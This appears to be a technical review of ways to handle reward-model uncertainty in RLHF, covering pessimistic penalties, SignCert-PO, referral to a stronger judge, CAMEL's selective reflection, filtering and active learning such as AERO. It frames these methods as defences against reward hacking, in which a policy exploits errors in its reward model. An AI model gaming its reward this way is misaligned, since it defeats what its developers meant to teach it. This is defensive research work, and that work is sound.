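How large should the penalty be? Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the average, the worst case and the uncertainty-weighted rule from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

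The expectation is over the plausible scores for an answer, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The result approaches the average score as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. For answer B, with scores of 5, 3 and 1, β = 1 gives 1.96 and β = 0.1 gives 1.11. If the plausible scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β), which Hahami and colleagues recommend as the default for small ensembles.

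That default looks unsafe at the KL weights developers often use. At Coste and colleagues' weight of 0.01, the default sets λ to 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in their best-of-N tests. Answer B would then score about −130, even though every member gave it at least 1. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be too pessimistic when β is small. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%, which a large λ would magnify.

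Penalizing each answer separately can also be too pessimistic. The worst plausible score for a long answer might come from assuming that people dislike length, while the worst for a short answer comes from assuming that they like it. These assumptions can't both be true. In 2024, Zhang, Ton and colleagues introduced a method that instead looks for one pessimistic reward function to apply to all the answers. It measures rewards relative to a set of acceptable reference answers, so that pessimism does not discourage every answer. In an evaluation that included human judgments, they report better policies than with ordinary PPO or earlier uncertainty penalties.

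Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on whether the advantage has the right sign. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move to flip an answer's sign:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the reward model's internal representation of the answer and $\bar h$ is the average over the group. The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_i$. With ε = 0.1, an answer with an advantage of 0.5 at a distance of 2 from the average has a Δ of 0.25, and its advantage falls to 0.3. At a distance of 10, Δ is 0.05 and the advantage becomes −0.5. The method therefore shrinks some updates and reverses the most fragile ones.

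This method needs only one reward model and no access to that model's training data. In gold-model tests on summaries and general instructions, it had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of an ensemble penalty and Zhang, Ton and colleagues' method. But a small Δ shows only that a sign is easy to flip, so if the reward model firmly favors a bad answer, this method leaves that update almost unchanged.

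### Asking a stronger judge

An uncertainty penalty makes the policy more cautious but doesn't improve the predictor's accuracy. Xu, Lu and colleagues instead send a pair to DeepSeek-R1, a slower reasoning judge, when their SNGP model's epistemic uncertainty about it is high. They don't send pairs just because the margin is small, since a better judge can't settle a pair on which people are divided. If R1 declares a tie, they set the pair's difference to zero.

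To check that the choice of pairs mattered, they also sent R1 the same number of pairs at random. The table gives accuracy on the two benchmarks:

| Share of pairs referred | RewardBench, by uncertainty | RewardBench, at random | RM-Bench, by uncertainty | RM-Bench, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 9.2% / 10.7% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24.1% / 26.7% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
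| 42.5% / 44.1% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

(The first share in each row is for RewardBench and the second for RM-Bench.)

On RewardBench, referring the 274 most uncertain pairs to R1 helped as much as referring 1,270 random ones. It also took 245 seconds instead of 541, even though R1 takes longer to judge uncertain pairs. Referring 42.5% of pairs closed 4.3 points of the 5-point gap between the pairwise model and R1.

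Referring uncertain pairs to R1 closed less of the accuracy gap on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more polished style. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 65.3% with 44.1% of all pairs referred, but R1 alone reached 78.9%. The pairwise model was evidently confident about many of its remaining mistakes, so those pairs never went to R1.

The gains from training were much smaller. Xu, Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with several referral thresholds:

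| Pairs referred | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, by uncertainty | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| 9.0%, by uncertainty | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| 18.3%, by uncertainty | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| 6.4%, at random | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| 9.3%, at random | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| 17.5%, at random | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

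At the highest referral rate, uncertainty-based referral beat random referral by 1.3 points on Arena-Hard and no referral by 1.7. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, so a win rate near 29% has a sampling error of about ±4 points. The results table gives one figure per setting and no spread across repeat runs. Sending 6.4% of pairs to R1 at random appears to have lowered the Arena-Hard score from 28.1% to 26.5%. It is hard to see why better verdicts would do that, so the drop may indicate how much runs vary.

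Uncertainty-based referral beat random referral at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, though not on MT-Bench. The direction of these results is more convincing than any single gap. Referring cases based on uncertainty probably helps a little, but measuring how much would take several runs per setting.

The effect may have been small partly because the policy's answers rarely looked unfamiliar. The threshold that referred over 40% of benchmark pairs referred only 9% of pairs in training. The researchers did not train a policy with R1 judging every pair, so it is unclear how much there was to gain.

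### Reasoning longer on close calls

A developer can also have a single model do both jobs. In CAMEL, Zhu and colleagues train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give a one-token verdict, A or B, and to reconsider in writing only if it was unsure. The confidence score is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two verdicts:

$$c = \left|\log \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}\right|$$

The default threshold is 5, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.3%. A first verdict with 95% probability scores only 2.9, so the model would still reconsider it.

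After ordinary fine-tuning on preference data, the model is trained with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 if its final verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. Each training pair appears twice, once with the first verdict forced to be A and once with it forced to be B. The model therefore has to learn both to overturn wrong first verdicts and to confirm right ones.

| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
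|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reflects | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Reflects when unsure | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Always reflects | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

The 82.9% that Zhu and colleagues highlight is the score of the CAMEL version that always reflects. The selective version keeps about 70% of the gain from reflection, and at this threshold it was more accurate than two 32-billion-parameter reasoning judges while writing far fewer tokens. One of those judges averages roughly 1,000 tokens per pair, while CAMEL writes one token when it stops at its first verdict.

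Reflection corrected more verdicts than it spoiled, with a net gain of 77 on RewardBench and 1,233 on RM-Bench. The forced first verdicts seem to matter less than the paper suggests. A version trained without them averaged 82.7% when it always reflected, almost the same as CAMEL, and 79.2% when it never did, which is better than CAMEL's 76.8%. (That version did get twice as many attempts per training pair, to make up for seeing each pair only once.)

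These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether CAMEL would train a better policy. Using it as a reward is also risky, because the verdict gap doesn't distinguish disagreement among people from the predictor's lack of knowledge, and the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Given two equally good Hawaii posts, the model would use extra tokens to reflect and then have to pick a winner, so training would reward a difference that people don't agree on.

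### Dropping uncertain pairs

Dropping a pair takes no extra computation. It also makes sense when the label comes from the same predictor whose confidence is low. Suppose a predictor labels pairs for direct preference optimization and is right on 55% of its least confident ones. Early in training, 55 out of 100 such labels push the policy in the right direction and 45 in the wrong one, for a net gain of 10. For 100 pairs on which the predictor is right 90% of the time, the net gain is 80.

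Strict filtering still has a cost, because it shrinks the dataset. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) measured this on a task in which a model identifies the attributes of products. The researchers kept only training pairs whose label had a consistency score above a threshold:

| Threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training | 83.0% | 85.7% | 83.1% | 82.5% |

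The strictest filter performed worst, slightly below the loosest. The best threshold will differ between tasks, especially since product attributes have correct answers and many preferences do not.

Filtering by human confidence has limits too, because an annotator's stated confidence does not show whether that person's labels are dependable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) removed the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about, then trained on the rest. A method that estimated each annotator's reliability gave better results on every measure.

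The main objection to filtering out hard pairs is that a model can learn the most from them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) filters out easy pairs instead. To train a new reward model, it generates extra pairs with a known intended label, then discards those that an existing reward model already gets right with confidence. Its threshold excludes a pair if the existing model gives the intended winner a 95% chance, but keeps pairs at 60% or 10%.

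The two practices conflict less than they seem to because their labels come from different sources. A predictor's own guess on a hard pair contains little information, so dropping it loses little, but an independent label on that pair can correct the predictor and is worth keeping. The objection is stronger when uncertainty is concentrated in one topic. If a predictor is unsure about most tax questions, filtering removes most of them from the training data, and any improvement in the policy's tax answers then depends mainly on what it learns from other topics.

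### Sending uncertain pairs to people

If hard pairs are informative but the predictor can't label them, it makes sense to spend the human labeling budget on them. This is called active learning. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that generating extra answers is cheap while human labels are expensive, so a developer can sample many answers and choose which pairs to show people. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) chooses pairs using upper and lower bounds on each predicted preference. If answer A's score could plausibly be between 1 and 3 and answer B's between 0 and 2, the chance that people prefer A could be anywhere from 27% to 95%, so a label would be valuable.

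*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) combines several of these approaches in one training loop. The policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each member of an ensemble of reward models votes for the best one. When the votes are widely split, an oracle labels one pair of answers. Otherwise, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the oracle's so that it does not learn from its own predictions.

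AERO also uses the two kinds of uncertainty separately. It keeps pairs on which the members confidently disagree, but discards pairs for which they agree on a probability near 50%, because another label for those would probably add little information.

The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, with the number of oracle labels in parentheses. Online DPO gets an oracle label for every pair. SEA is an earlier method that also mixes oracle labels with labels from an ensemble.

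| Policy | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO matched or beat SEA with 30% to 40% fewer labels. Singhal and colleagues also ran a version that sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but chose them at random. Across three repeat runs with the smaller Llama model, AERO had a higher average win rate than the random version at every label budget, with the oracle itself as the judge. This is better evidence for using uncertainty to choose what to label during training than Xu, Lu and colleagues' single runs, though it comes from a 1-billion-parameter policy.

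Dropping contested pairs made only a small difference, and only in the second half of training. The test may understate the value of dropping them, because the oracle was a reward model that labelled even the closest pairs consistently. People would disagree on those pairs. Singhal and colleagues leave tests with real human feedback to future work.

Earlier attempts at active learning were less successful. Christiano and colleagues chose the clips on which their ensemble disagreed most, but in some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty did not beat random sampling for training language reward models. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model.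 AERO differs from that study in several ways, including its filter for contested pairs and its use of the remaining prompts, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

Labeling only the pairs that ensemble members disagree on also leaves their shared mistakes uncorrected. If every member favors lists, they will all prefer a list to a better paragraph, and that pair won't be labeled. Adding some random pairs to each round of labeling reduces the efficiency gain but gives people a chance to catch such mistakes.
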